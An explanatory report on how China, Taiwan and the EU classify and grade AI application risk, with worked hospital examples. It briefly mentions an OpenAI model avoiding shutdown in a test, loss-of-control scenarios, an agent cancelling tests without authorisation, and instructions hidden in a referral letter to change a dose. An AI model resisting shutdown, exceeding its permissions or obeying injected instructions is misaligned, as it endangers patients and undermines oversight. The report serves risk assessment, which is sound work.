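# Classifying and grading AI security risk: how to design tiers that work and stay current

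## What classifying and grading AI risk means

A graded risk assessment is a procedure for deciding how much protection an AI system needs. The assessor classifies the system by the kinds of harm it could cause and grades it by how serious the risk is. Each grade carries its own duties. The aim is to match effort to risk, so software that helps to diagnose cancer should get checks that a spelling corrector doesn't need. The European Union's AI Act is based on this principle, and several AI companies apply a version of it to their own models. Since 2024, China has been building a five-grade scheme for AI applications in every industry.

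When a hospital buys software that marks possible tumours on chest scans for a radiologist, it assesses the application, meaning the software together with its use and setting, because the same software could do other jobs elsewhere. In July 2026 TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published a draft standard for classifying such applications in three respects. China Briefing (2026), a publication for foreign investors, lists these as the setting, the task, and the capability and autonomy of the system. The scan software's setting is healthcare, its task is decision support, and it has little autonomy because a doctor decides. Classifying the software this way helps the assessor see which harms to look for, such as missed tumours, false alarms that lead to needless biopsies, leaked patient records, and images altered by an intruder, but it does not rank the software.

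The assessor grades the risk separately, on a Chinese scale that runs from low through moderate, considerable and major to extremely serious. Suppose the assessor chooses considerable, the third grade. TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft general guide to AI application security, then requires every organisation that builds or runs the application to be rated at least three for its competence in AI security. If a supplier is rated two, it has to improve or the hospital has to find another.

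If the hospital used the same software only to train students on old, anonymised scans, a mistake would harm no patient, so the grade would probably fall and the weaker supplier could stay. Letting the software issue diagnoses without a doctor would raise the grade. It would also conflict with TC260's June 2026 draft guide for healthcare, which keeps physicians as the decision-makers, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026).

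### Hazard, likelihood and severity

Grading uses a few ideas from ordinary risk management. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, here the software's tendency to overlook small tumours. Likelihood is how probable the harm is over a stated period or number of uses. Severity is how bad the harm would be, such as months of delayed treatment or perhaps a death. The unit of likelihood matters because an error that affects one scan in ten thousand would occur about a hundred times a year in a national screening programme that reads a million scans annually.

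Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards are counted, and residual risk is what remains after. Suppose a thousand patients with tumours pass through the hospital in a year, and the software misses the tumour in 5 per cent of them, or fifty people. If a radiologist also reads every scan and catches nine in ten of those misses, five patients' tumours are still missed. If the radiologists have come to trust the software and catch only six in ten, the number rises to twenty.

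An assessor has to decide whether a grade describes inherent or residual risk, and use it consistently. A grade for inherent risk shows how strong the safeguards need to be, while a grade for residual risk shows whether they are good enough. Confusing the two is dangerous because it can lead people to remove a safeguard that the grade depends on. A hospital might grade the scan reader low because a second reading keeps misses to five a year. If it then dropped the second reading because low-grade software does not need one, misses would return to fifty a year.

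In the English text of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (TC260, 2024), "inherent" risks are those that come from the technology itself, such as poisoned training data, rather than from its use. The term does not refer to the level of risk before safeguards are applied.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

English distinguishes safety (protection against accidents) from security (protection against people who mean harm). Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both, so translators have to choose. TC260 chose "safety" for the official English title of its framework. SESEC (2025), a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, called the same document the AI Security Governance Framework, and China Daily (2024) also reported on a framework for "artificial intelligence security". TC260's English text of the first version uses both words in one heading,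 "Safety and security risks".

The difference in titles is harmless once a reader knows its cause, but the breadth of the word affects the assessment. TC260 listed hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact, beside adversarial attack, in which someone alters the input to mislead the model. The scan reader may miss a tumour because of poor training or because an intruder altered the image, and a Chinese grade counts both possibilities. A company whose existing security rating considers only attackers has done just part of this work.

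### The older schemes behind the five grades

China graded computer systems long before it graded AI. Its multi-level protection scheme assigns each information system to one of five levels, and the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators to comply with the scheme. Under the grading standard, GB/T 22240, an operator assumes that the system has failed or been compromised by an attacker, then sets the level according to whose interests would suffer and how badly.

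| Whose interests suffer | Damage | Serious damage | Especially serious damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, companies and other organisations | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Social order and the public interest | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| National security | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The operator does this twice, once for harm to the information and once for loss of the service, and the higher level applies to the system. A hospital's main records system is level 3 because its loss would seriously disturb a public service.

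Harm to private persons alone, however grave, never raises a system above level 2, because the higher levels are reserved for harm to public order or the state. If the same table were used for AI, a fatal misdiagnosis could rate higher only if someone argued that it disturbed public order. The table also leaves out likelihood. This is tolerable for a database, where the worry is a breakdown or a break-in, but an AI application can do harm at a steady rate while working normally. TC260's 2026 draft standard has the assessor weigh probability alongside severity.

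The other model is data grading under the Data Security Law of 2021 and the standard GB/T 43697. An organisation first classifies its data by industry and business purpose, then grades it as general, important or core according to the damage that a leak, alteration or misuse would do. The AI scheme uses the same order and the same phrase for it, *fenlei fenji* ("classify and grade").

An AI grade applies alongside the older ones. An appendix to TC260's general guide lists the protection scheme and data grading among the requirements that also apply to AI applications. The hospital therefore has a protection level for its information system, a grade for its patient data and a grade for the scan reader, and the three can differ.

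### The documents and their legal force

In its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles published in October 2023, the Chinese government called for AI to be tested by risk level and managed by class and grade. 郭 and 冯 (2026) quote this call in *迈向敏捷治理，构建基础教育人工智能应用分类分级治理体系*, an article on AI in schools.

TC260 followed on 9 September 2024 with the AI Safety Governance Framework, now known as Framework 1.0. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, steered the release. According to Geopolitechs' newsletter post *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the committee consulted people across the AI industry and produced something closer to a toolbox than a law. In its only paragraph on grading, TC260 recommended ranking AI systems by features, functions and setting, and registering those above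 "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity. It gave no scale for the ranking and no figure for the threshold.

Framework 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, introduced a scale of five risk grades. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* identifies the grades as one of the two main changes, along with a longer list of risks. Assessors were to base the grade on the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. According to the official announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, the national computer emergency response centre organised the work with research institutes and companies, under the CAC's guidance. The announcement calls the result a "technical document" of TC260. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, note that the framework's acknowledgments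 include Alibaba and Huawei. Geopolitechs says Framework 1.0 had three families of risk, but that version's text has only two, and the family for wider effects on society was added in 2.0.

The general guide came next, as a consultation draft in January 2026. TC260 lists twenty-two drafting organisations, with the China Electronics Standardization Institute first. The others include the statistics centre of the National Health Commission, two of the largest state banks, Huawei, Xiaomi and Alibaba's cloud arm. For grading, the guide refers readers to "relevant national standards", but the standard in question did not appear in draft until six months later.

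That draft appeared on 15 July 2026. Mok (2026), in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, names the TC260 secretariat as the issuer. The draft has the same five grades as Framework 2.0, but their translations vary. China Briefing uses "general", "relatively serious" and "extraordinarily major" where the English version of Framework 2.0 uses "moderate", "considerable" and "extremely serious".

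The deadline for public comment was almost certainly 13 September 2026, although China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* both give the year as 2027, and China Briefing remarks on the unusual length of the window. The committee usually allows sixty days, and sixty days from 15 July 2026 is 13 September 2026. USITO (2026), a trade body for American technology companies in China, reports that TC260 opened another batch of drafts on 26 August 2026 with a deadline of 25 October, exactly sixty days later. In 2024 the committee allowed about as long for a draft on generative AI, judging by the closing date in *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024). Only TC260's own notice could confirm the date, but a company should assume that the consultation has closed.

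TC260 released Framework 3.0, the successor to Framework 2.0, on 14 September 2026, again under the CAC's guidance. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, the bodies TC260 named first this time were the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) still uses setting, intelligence and scale as the dimensions for grading. It has an appendix on grading principles and a new one on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The state broadcaster's report, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), describes more emphasis than before on classification and grading, and on matching measures to the grade.

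In its January guide, TC260 refers assessors specifically to Framework 2.0 to identify risks, but that version predates the appendix on agents added in the new version. A grading record should therefore name the version the assessor used.

None of these documents is binding by itself. The January guide is one of TC260's practice guides, which are technical documents that publicise and explain standards. The 2026 draft, once final, would normally become a recommended national standard (marked GB/T), not a mandatory one. But China Briefing points out that regulators often use recommended standards to judge whether a company has obeyed a binding law. Those laws carry heavy penalties, such as up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover for mishandling personal information. State-owned enterprises may also write the standard into their tenders before any law requires it.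 In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng similarly calls Framework 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow although it is not mandatory.

### Domestic roadmap or diplomacy

How much weight a company should give a non-binding framework depends on its intended audience. If the framework is meant chiefly for foreign governments, Chinese inspectors might never apply the five grades. Sheehan and Singer set out the case for that reading before rejecting it. TC260 said the first version served to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments. Both versions call for international cooperation and came with an official English translation. The state press has also emphasized global collaboration in presenting Framework 2.0, including in the headline of Lin (2025), *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration,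 Risk Management*.

Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the framework is primarily a roadmap for domestic standards. They note that it was released at China's own Cybersecurity Week, while Chinese diplomats presented a different initiative at the United Nations General Assembly a week later. Their stronger evidence is that within four months of Framework 1.0's release, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by the following autumn. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, the committee was already recruiting organisations to draft the grading standard.

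Developments since Sheehan and Singer wrote in October 2025 have strengthened their case. The general guide and the draft grading standard both appeared within ten months of Framework 2.0, and in July 2026, China Briefing reports, TC260 sought participants to draft further documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting. Such sector-specific documents suggest that the framework is more than a diplomatic gesture. According to Geopolitechs, China is taking this route because the CAC has grown cautious about issuing new binding rules on AI and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. China also dropped a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 legislative agenda, which leaves much of the practical work of defining AI risk to technical standards. Foreign readers are a secondary audience. Sheehan and Singer think China hopes to lead by example, offering other countries a worked-out approach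 without preparing the ground for any particular treaty.

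## Choosing what to assess and which risks to cover

Before looking for risks, an assessor has to decide whether the grade will apply to a model, an application or an organisation. Suppose a developer sells one base model (a general-purpose language model that other companies build on) to a game studio, a bank and a hospital. The studio uses it to write dialogue for characters, the bank to answer customers' questions about loans, and the hospital to draft medication orders from patients' notes.

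An assessment of the model covers what all the buyers have in common. The assessor can measure how often the model invents facts, how easily a user can get around its restrictions through prompts, and whether it gives usable help with weapons. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a state research institute, reports in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (a study of AI safety governance in industry) that language models hallucinated in more than 10 per cent of outputs in its tests, and models that also handle images or sound in more than 30 per cent. But the same error rate has different consequences for the three buyers. An invented fact in the game is an odd detail in the story, while in the bank it may be an interest rate that doesn't exist, and in the hospital a wrong dose. A single grade for the model would therefore be too strict for the studio or too lax for the hospital.

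An assessment of the application picks up these differences, but the buyer can see little of the model inside. The academy points out that companies building on someone else's model don't know its training data or parameters, so they can only add protection from outside, such as a filter or a database of checked facts. The hospital might discover that wrong doses reach the pharmacy without learning that a poisoned medical text in the training data caused them. Applications also change: if the bank lets its chatbot approve small loans, the chatbot becomes a new application, even if it keeps its name. The assessor should therefore write down exactly what the grade covers: the model version, the task, the setting, the users, and what the system may do without a person's approval.

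An assessment of the organisation shows whether anyone would notice a fault and act on it. The bank probably has a compliance department and a procedure for shutting down a faulty system, while the studio may have neither. But size doesn't guarantee competence. According to the academy, AI security in large companies usually belongs to one business unit, which struggles to coordinate the IT, research and legal departments that are also involved. An assessment of the application alone could miss this, because the safeguards would all exist on paper. The application still needs to be assessed, since even a well-run hospital can buy a bad model.

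The application is the best main unit to assess because most harm depends on how the AI is used. TC260 chose it for both its general guide and the 2026 draft standard. The assessor should still ask the developer for the model's test results and check the organisation separately. Some risks require assessing the model itself, such as dangerous capabilities that exist before anyone builds an application and flaws in a shared model that carry over to many products.

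### The three families of risk in Framework 2.0

Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0. TC260 sorted them by origin into three categories: risks inherent in the technology, risks that arise in its application, and derivative effects on society.

Inherent risks include decisions that nobody can explain, bias learned from training data, and vulnerability to adversarial attacks. The base model would have these risks whether it was used in a game, a bank or a hospital.

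Application risks include deepfakes used for fraud, flaws in chips or software, and the spread of weapons knowledge. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes TC260's explanation that training data may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some systems can also retrieve outside documents. Extremists could use such a system to learn how to design and make a weapon. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 proposes keeping sensitive material out of the training data. Only the model's developer can do that, so the hospital has no control over this risk, even though TC260 places it in the application family. An assessor should record who can reduce each risk, because the family doesn't show it.

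Derivative risks come mostly from the widespread use of AI. TC260's examples include falling demand for labour, pressure on electricity, land and water, and emotional dependence on products that imitate people. It also warned that reliance on AI could weaken people's ability to study and do research independently.

Loss of human control is also classed as a derivative risk. TC260 considered it possible that AI would make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself, acquire outside resources and end up "vying with humanity for control", in the translation that Jiang quotes. Its countermeasures include circuit breakers and a one-click stop for extreme situations. The classification is odd because people would first lose control of particular systems, whereas job losses build up across thousands of ordinary ones. A hospital can test whether a stop command works on its own agent, but it can't work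 out its share of national unemployment. The academy says the probability of job displacement, or of AI's use in biological and chemical weapons, is hard to calculate. Most derivative risks are therefore a matter for regulators, who can see the combined effect of many applications.

TC260 kept the three families in Framework 3.0, although the third is "secondary" in one heading of the English text and "derivative" in another. The new version also separately lists the risks of agents and of embodied AI, such as robots. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview, Wen Yuheng explains the change by saying that agents' online actions now have effects in the physical world.

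### The five domains of the draft standard

TC260's 2026 draft standard groups risks differently from Framework 2.0. Its appendix has five domains, which China Briefing lists as cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. Cognition means influence on what people think and believe. The domains mostly describe where harm occurs, while the families in Framework 2.0 describe where it starts, so an assessor can't convert one list directly into the other.

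| Risk | Family in Framework 2.0 | Likely domain in the draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Bias learned from training data | Inherent | Ethics |
| Exploitable flaw in software | Application | Cyber systems |
| Deepfake used for fraud | Application | Information |
| Help with making a weapon | Application | The physical world |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Derivative | Cognition and derivative risks |

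No domain is reserved for inherent risks. Poisoned training data could cause a wrong dose, a leaked record or a slanted answer, each in a different domain. An assessor who works only from the domains may find the wrong dose but never check the training data. It is safer to go through the families first to find causes, then file each resulting harm under a domain.

### Taiwan's four steps

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026) issued *人工智慧風險分類框架* (the AI Risk Classification Framework) on 7 July 2026 under Article 16 of the AI Basic Act. The framework sets out a complete procedure and includes a blank form. Each industry's regulators must follow the procedure when they make rules for AI in their field. The framework does not cover military uses.

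The regulator begins with an inventory of how its industry uses AI or plans to. For each use, it describes the purpose and process, the technology, and the people who build, operate or are affected by the system. Each use needs to be assessed separately, so the unit of assessment is again the application.

Next, the regulator checks the use against 20 subtypes of risk. The ministry's three groups resemble the families in Framework 2.0.

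| Group | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| A. Design flaws in the system | A1 security flaws and attacks; A2 lack of transparency; A3 behaviour that departs from human intentions; A4 dangerous capabilities; A5 privacy; A6 intellectual property; A7 discrimination; A8 false or misleading information |
| B. Operation and contact with people | B1 over-reliance; B2 loss of human autonomy; B3 illegal content; B4 fraud and deepfakes; B5 use in cyberattacks; B6 unauthorised acts by agents |
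| C. Effects on society and the environment | C1 unbalanced competition between companies or states; C2 concentrated power; C3 inequality and worse jobs; C4 damage to the value of human creative work; C5 environmental harm; C6 manipulation of public opinion |

The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "not applicable". "No" means the risk has some connection with the use but falls below the threshold for further assessment. "Not applicable" means the use has no source of that risk. Recording the difference helps later reviewers, who will want to recheck the "no" answers when the system changes.

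The third step is to judge whether each risk marked "yes" could do severe harm to national security, fundamental rights, life, property, social order or the environment. The regulator must leave existing laws, administrative measures and technical safeguards out of this judgement. The possibility of severe harm is enough, even if none has happened. A single "yes" at this step makes the use high-risk under Article 17 of the Act. Taiwan therefore has two grades, compared with China's five, and its grading depends much less on likelihood.

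The regulator considers safeguards only in the last step. It rates existing measures as sufficient, partial, insufficient or absent, then plans new ones where there are gaps. The new measures range from industry guidelines to prior approval. A ban is possible if the use endangers interests that the Act protects, such as life, and current technology can't control the risk. The ministry also wants regulators to weigh what society would lose by not adopting the AI.

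Judging severity before accounting for safeguards stops a regulator from calling a use harmless because of a filter that might fail or a rule that might be repealed. But it gives a supplier with excellent safeguards the same high-risk label as a careless one. The rule is also hard to apply to limits built into a product. A medical agent with no connection to the prescribing system can't send an order, and the ministry gives no test for whether that limit is a characteristic of the application or a technical safeguard. A workable test would be to count a limit as a characteristic only if removing it would mean building a different product. Under that test, a setting that an administrator can switch off would be a safeguard.

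For severe harm, a third possible answer is "hard to judge". The regulator must then set up continuing monitoring, collect comments from the people concerned and data on use, and reassess the risk at the next inventory. This is meant to catch signs of growing risk before anyone has confirmed harm. Allowing this answer is more honest than forcing a guess, but it could become a way to put off difficult questions, because the answer doesn't make a use high-risk and the ministry set no date for the next inventory. Whoever gives it should add a deadline and say what finding would change the answer to "yes".

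### The form filled in for a hospital agent

Although the ministry wrote the form for regulators, a hospital can use it for its own systems. For example, a hospital might have an agent that reads notes and laboratory results, drafts medication orders for a doctor to approve, and books follow-up tests without asking anyone. The hospital would record that purpose in the inventory and describe the technology as a bought-in language model connected to patient records and the booking system. It would list the developer, doctors, nurses, pharmacists and patients as the people concerned. The main entries in the risk table might look like this.

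| Subtype | What could happen | Severe harm before safeguards? | Interest at stake | Existing measures | New measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Security | An intruder hides instructions in a referral letter and the agent changes a dose | Yes | Life | Partial | Test the agent with hostile documents |
| A5 Privacy | The agent copies one patient's history into another's file | Yes | Fundamental rights | Partial | Give it access to one file at a time |
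| A7 Discrimination | Some groups of patients get later appointments | Hard to judge | Fundamental rights, life | None | Compare waiting times by group each month |
| A8 False information | The agent invents an allergy or a dose | Yes | Life | Partial | Check every order against a drug database |
| B1 Over-reliance | Doctors approve orders without reading them | Yes | Life | Insufficient | Insert known errors in a test system and count how many doctors catch |
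| B6 Unauthorised acts | The agent cancels an urgent test to free a slot | Yes | Life | Insufficient | Remove its power to cancel |

The doctor's approval does not change the "yes" for invented doses. The hospital counts the approval as an existing measure and rates it only "partial" because a tired doctor can miss an error. The hospital would also answer "yes" for lack of transparency (A2), since the ministry's examples of severe harm include a wrong diagnosis for which nobody is clearly responsible. It would probably answer "no" for illegal content (B3) and "not applicable" for damage to creative work (C4).

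The discrimination row is marked "hard to judge" because the hospital has not yet used the system and so has no data on waiting times. If monitoring later showed that patients who speak little Mandarin wait twice as long for urgent tests, the answer would become "yes". The other rows already make the agent high-risk, so the uncertain answer causes no delay. The uncertainty would matter far more for a system whose only serious risk was discrimination, such as software that only allocates appointments.

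### Testing a list against real incidents

A list of risks can look complete and still be hard to use. One way to test it is to have two people independently assign recorded incidents to its entries, then count how many incidents fit exactly one. Suppose that of 100 incidents, 70 fit one entry, 22 fit several and 8 fit none. The list covers 92 per cent of the incidents, but only 70 per cent clearly belong to a single entry. The list needs a new entry if most of the eight unmatched incidents are alike, and clearer wording for its existing entries if the two people often disagree.

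Assessors need the same facts about every incident. In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, a study of language-model risks, Jia, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that existing classifications were fragmented. They introduced a standard "risk label card", which an AI system and human experts use together to break down real security cases in the same way. Their classification has only two dimensions, inherent and application security, so it has no separate place for derivative risks.

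The academy describes several cases that can be used as a small test of Taiwan's list. In one, a class action alleges that recruitment software from Workday, an American company, discriminates against applicants over forty. This fits the list's entry on discrimination, for which the ministry gives hiring as an example.

Another case fits too many entries. In August 2025 an American couple sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their sixteen-year-old son to kill himself. The ministry includes emotional dependence under over-reliance (B1), but it also lists messages that encourage self-harm as an example of illegal content (B3). An assessor could also argue that the case belongs under behaviour that departs from human intentions (A3).

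A third case is Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computers. When companies used it to run models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, it left a network port open by default and required no password, so outsiders could steal information or disable the service. The closest entry is security flaws (A1), but the ministry's description mentions faults in algorithms, training data and hardware, whereas this fault was a default setting in supporting software. TC260 has widened its framework to cover the supply chain, 央广网 reports. An official of the CAC's data and technology centre told the broadcaster that regular professional testing for backdoors in open-source components is still lacking.

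Some harms have no good place on Taiwan's list. Suppose a hospital delivery robot runs into a patient on the floor because its vision isn't good enough to recognise them. Nobody has attacked the robot, its goal was correct, and it gave no misleading information. The ministry mentions accidents caused by automated systems, but under dangerous capabilities (A4), which it defines by abilities such as deception and acquiring resources. The list needs an entry for ordinary technical failure.

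Incidents can reveal a missing entry, but a lack of incidents doesn't show that an entry is unnecessary. A register of past harm will contain few or no weapons attacks made possible by AI, and deleting the risk for that reason would be reckless. Evidence about loss of control often comes from experiments. The academy cites a test by Palisade Research in which o3, an older OpenAI model, avoided being shut down in 7 of 100 runs. That behaviour could fall under A3, A4 or B6 on Taiwan's list.

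### Overlap, mixed categories and length

Overlapping entries are the easiest fault to find. The ministry gives false public-health messages that cause deaths as an example of severe harm under both misleading information (A8) and manipulation of public opinion (C6). Which entry applies depends on whether someone spread the messages on purpose, and an assessor often won't know that at first. In Taiwan's procedure the overlap adds some time but doesn't change the result, because one "yes" is enough. In a scheme that added up points, it would distort the result by counting one risk twice.

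Many lists also mix causes with harms. Taiwan's includes a cause (lack of transparency), an event (a cyberattack) and a harm (environmental damage). If a list has separate entries for data, false information and death, all three apply to a single chain of events in which poisoned training data leads an agent to recommend the wrong dose and the patient dies. The remedy is to sort risks by cause, event or harm and record the other two in separate columns. Taiwan's form partly does this, because the assessor marks the interest at stake separately from the subtype. China's draft standard sorts mainly by harm, but "derivative" in the name of its fourth domain refers to origin.

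Long lists of risks take many hours to work through. A hospital checking thirty AI applications against Taiwan's 20 subtypes would have to answer 600 questions. At ten minutes each, that would take 100 hours, not including time to plan safeguards. Framework 2.0's nearly thirty risks would take almost 150 hours. People filling in such long forms tend to copy the previous answers. The hospital can save time by grouping applications that share a model, a task and the same permissions, but it should not group them only because they share a supplier.

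### Short fixed lists and long open ones

AI companies often use much shorter lists for their models. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* currently focuses on catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. With so few areas, a developer can build demanding tests for each, run them on every new model and compare the results over time. Staff also know exactly what to examine, and minor problems don't distract them from dangers that could kill thousands of people.

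But neither the Workday lawsuit nor the teenager's death would fall within Meta's three areas. Meta can deal with such harms through other policies, while a hospital that used the list for its own assessment would miss almost everything likely to hurt its patients. A short list can also go out of date without anyone noticing, because assessors never look at what it leaves out.

The argument for an open list is that the risks change quickly. The academy argues that nobody knows the limits of current models and that new forms of risk keep appearing, so any account of them has to evolve. Taiwan's ministry has promised to review its 20 subtypes regularly, and tells regulators to watch for risks not yet on the list. TC260 covered agents separately in version 3.0, after they had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The disadvantage is that grades from different years may not be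 comparable, because an application can move up a grade when the list grows, even if its risk hasn't changed.

The better choice depends on what is being assessed. A short list suits a general-purpose model, because a developer can test for a few catastrophic abilities without knowing every future use. For an application, a sensible compromise is a fixed core of perhaps ten questions that every assessor answers, a supplement for the industry, and one open row for any other risk. The hospital's supplement would include wrong doses and delayed treatment, and the bank's would include unfair refusals of credit. Whoever maintains the list should read the open rows at least once a year and give any risk that keeps appearing there its own entry.

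## Grading an AI application

After identifying an application's risks, an assessor can grade it in two ways. If lawmakers have listed the high-risk uses, the assessor checks whether the application is on the list. Otherwise, the assessor scores how likely and how serious each risk is, then reads the grade off a scale. The European Union relies mostly on lists, while China is moving towards scores. Lists are quick to apply, but lawmakers have to foresee every use that matters. Scoring also works for uses they didn't foresee, but two careful assessors can give the same application different grades.

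### Grading by use in the European Union

The AI Act has few risk grades. According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Commission's original 2021 proposal separated unacceptable, high and limited risk. Unacceptable uses are illegal, high-risk systems carry most of the duties, and limited-risk uses mainly carry duties to inform people.

Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk grade. Under the first, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that comes under the EU laws listed in Annex I and must pass a check by an outside body. The second covers uses listed in Annex III. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a web page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration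 and justice.

The software that marks tumours on chest scans would be high-risk by the product route, because EU law treats diagnostic software as a medical device and requires an outside check for this kind of software. If a medical school used it only to show students old scans, neither route would apply. If the school also used it to mark the students' exams, it would be high-risk again, because Annex III includes the evaluation of learning. These grades don't depend on how often the software misses a tumour or how many people it affects. Similarly, an AI system that a bank uses to judge the creditworthiness of fifty customers has the same grade as one used to judge five million.

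Article 6(3) makes an exception for Annex III uses that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can qualify if it does one of four things:

- carries out a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review
- prepares for an assessment listed in Annex III

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or performance at work.

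Recruitment software that only converts CVs into one format performs a narrow procedural task, so its developer can claim the exception. Software that ranks applicants profiles them, so it stays high-risk. A tool that shortens each CV to ten lines is harder to classify. Its developer could call this preparation for the recruiter's decision, but if the summary omits the one job that qualifies an applicant, the recruiter will probably reject that person. The developer makes the first judgement, even though a lower grade would save it money. It must record its reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request.

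The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) gives guidance on doubtful cases. It has one part on general principles and one on each annex, with examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. The Commission warns that the examples are not exhaustive and that it may update them. This year's amendments to the Act postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products. Latvijas Banka still calls the guidelines a draft on a page that reflects those amendments, so an assessor should check for a final text before relying on an example.

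Nobody seems to have published a study of how often two assessors agree when applying Article 6. The closest evidence is from 2023, when appliedAI, a German industry initiative, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft Act. It classed 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as not high-risk, and could not classify the other 40 per cent. The final wording and the guidelines should have reduced the unclassified share, but the size of the reduction is unknown.

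CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes classification as identifying observable characteristics of a system and attaching a predefined label. People are likely to disagree about a label when it depends on something hard to observe. For example, anyone can see whether software ranks applicants, but whether a summary materially influences a decision is a matter of opinion until someone compares decisions made with and without it. A company with many systems could look for such disagreements by giving the same twenty descriptions to two lawyers separately and comparing their answers.

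### China's factors and the steps of the draft standard

SESEC lists three factors for grading an AI application under Framework 2.0: setting, level of intelligence and scale. Each is easy to judge on its own. A hospital is a more dangerous setting than a game studio, an agent that acts alone has a higher level of intelligence than a tool that offers suggestions, and a system with ten million users can do more harm than one with ten users. In Framework 3.0, TC260 presents these factors as examples, which leaves room for others.

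An application often rates high on one factor and low on another. The scan reader is used in a sensitive setting, but it has little autonomy and serves one hospital. A companion chatbot is used in an ordinary setting, but it holds long conversations on its own and may have tens of millions of users. Unless the three factors are weighted, a grader cannot determine which of the two deserves the higher grade.

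The 2026 draft standard has a more definite procedure. The assessor first describes the application by setting, task and capability. China Briefing gives content generation, decision support and autonomous control as examples of tasks. The assessor then looks for risks in the five domains, judges how likely and severe each risk is, and assigns a grade from 1 (low) to 5 (extremely serious).

Scale is no longer one of the main headings, but it still affects the result. Suppose an agent's error could kill a patient and would occur about once in twenty years at a single hospital. If five hundred hospitals use the same agent, the error will occur about twenty-five times a year across all of them. A hospital might call the risk rare while the supplier calls it frequent, and both would be right for the number of hospitals they are considering. The record should therefore state how many sites or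 users each likelihood covers.

The table below shows how such a procedure could work. Its boundaries are invented for illustration, so an assessor preparing a formal grade needs TC260's own criteria. Here "rare" means less than once in ten years at one hospital, "frequent" means more than once a month, and "occasional" is anything in between.

| Severity | Rare | Occasional | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
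| Inconvenience | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harm that staff can put right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Lasting injury or a death | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Many deaths or harm to the whole country | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The hospital agent that drafts medication orders and books tests sometimes invents a dose that could kill a patient, which is a grade 4 risk. It rarely cancels an urgent test, but doing so could cause lasting injury, so that risk is grade 3. Two other risks are grade 2: every week it books some test twice, which is a frequent inconvenience, and it occasionally sends a patient to the wrong clinic, which staff can correct.

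### The highest-grade rule

Under the draft standard, the hospital agent is a grade 4 application because its most serious risk is grade 4. China Briefing describes the principle as applying the highest and strictest standard. Averaging the agent's four risk grades would give 2.75, which rounds to 3. Averaging would also let the supplier lower the grade by listing trivial risks. Adding four at grade 1 would bring the average below 2, although the agent would be just as likely to invent a lethal dose.

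The rule also has drawbacks. An application with ten separate grade 3 risks gets the same grade as an application with one, even though users of the first are much more likely to come to harm. A single mistake can also inflate the overall grade. Suppose an assessor scores twenty risks and has a 5 per cent chance of grading each one too high. If any such mistake would raise the overall grade, the chance of an inflated result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Assessors who list more risks will therefore put more applications in the upper grades, even if the applications are no more dangerous.

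A second assessor can correct much of this by independently checking the one or two risks that set the grade. Recording how many other risks came close also helps. An organisation could raise an application by one grade when several risks are just below the next step and could harm the same people. But it would need to decide in advance how many such risks justify the increase, or assessors will choose a number that gives the result they want.

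The grade also depends on whether safeguards count. China Briefing advises companies to plan the product, the scope of its use and human oversight around a target grade, because changing a live application will cost much more. It assumes that oversight can lower a grade, whereas Taiwan's regulators judge severity before counting safeguards. If a hospital lowers the agent's grade from 4 to 3 because a doctor approves each order, it should record that approval as a condition of the grade.

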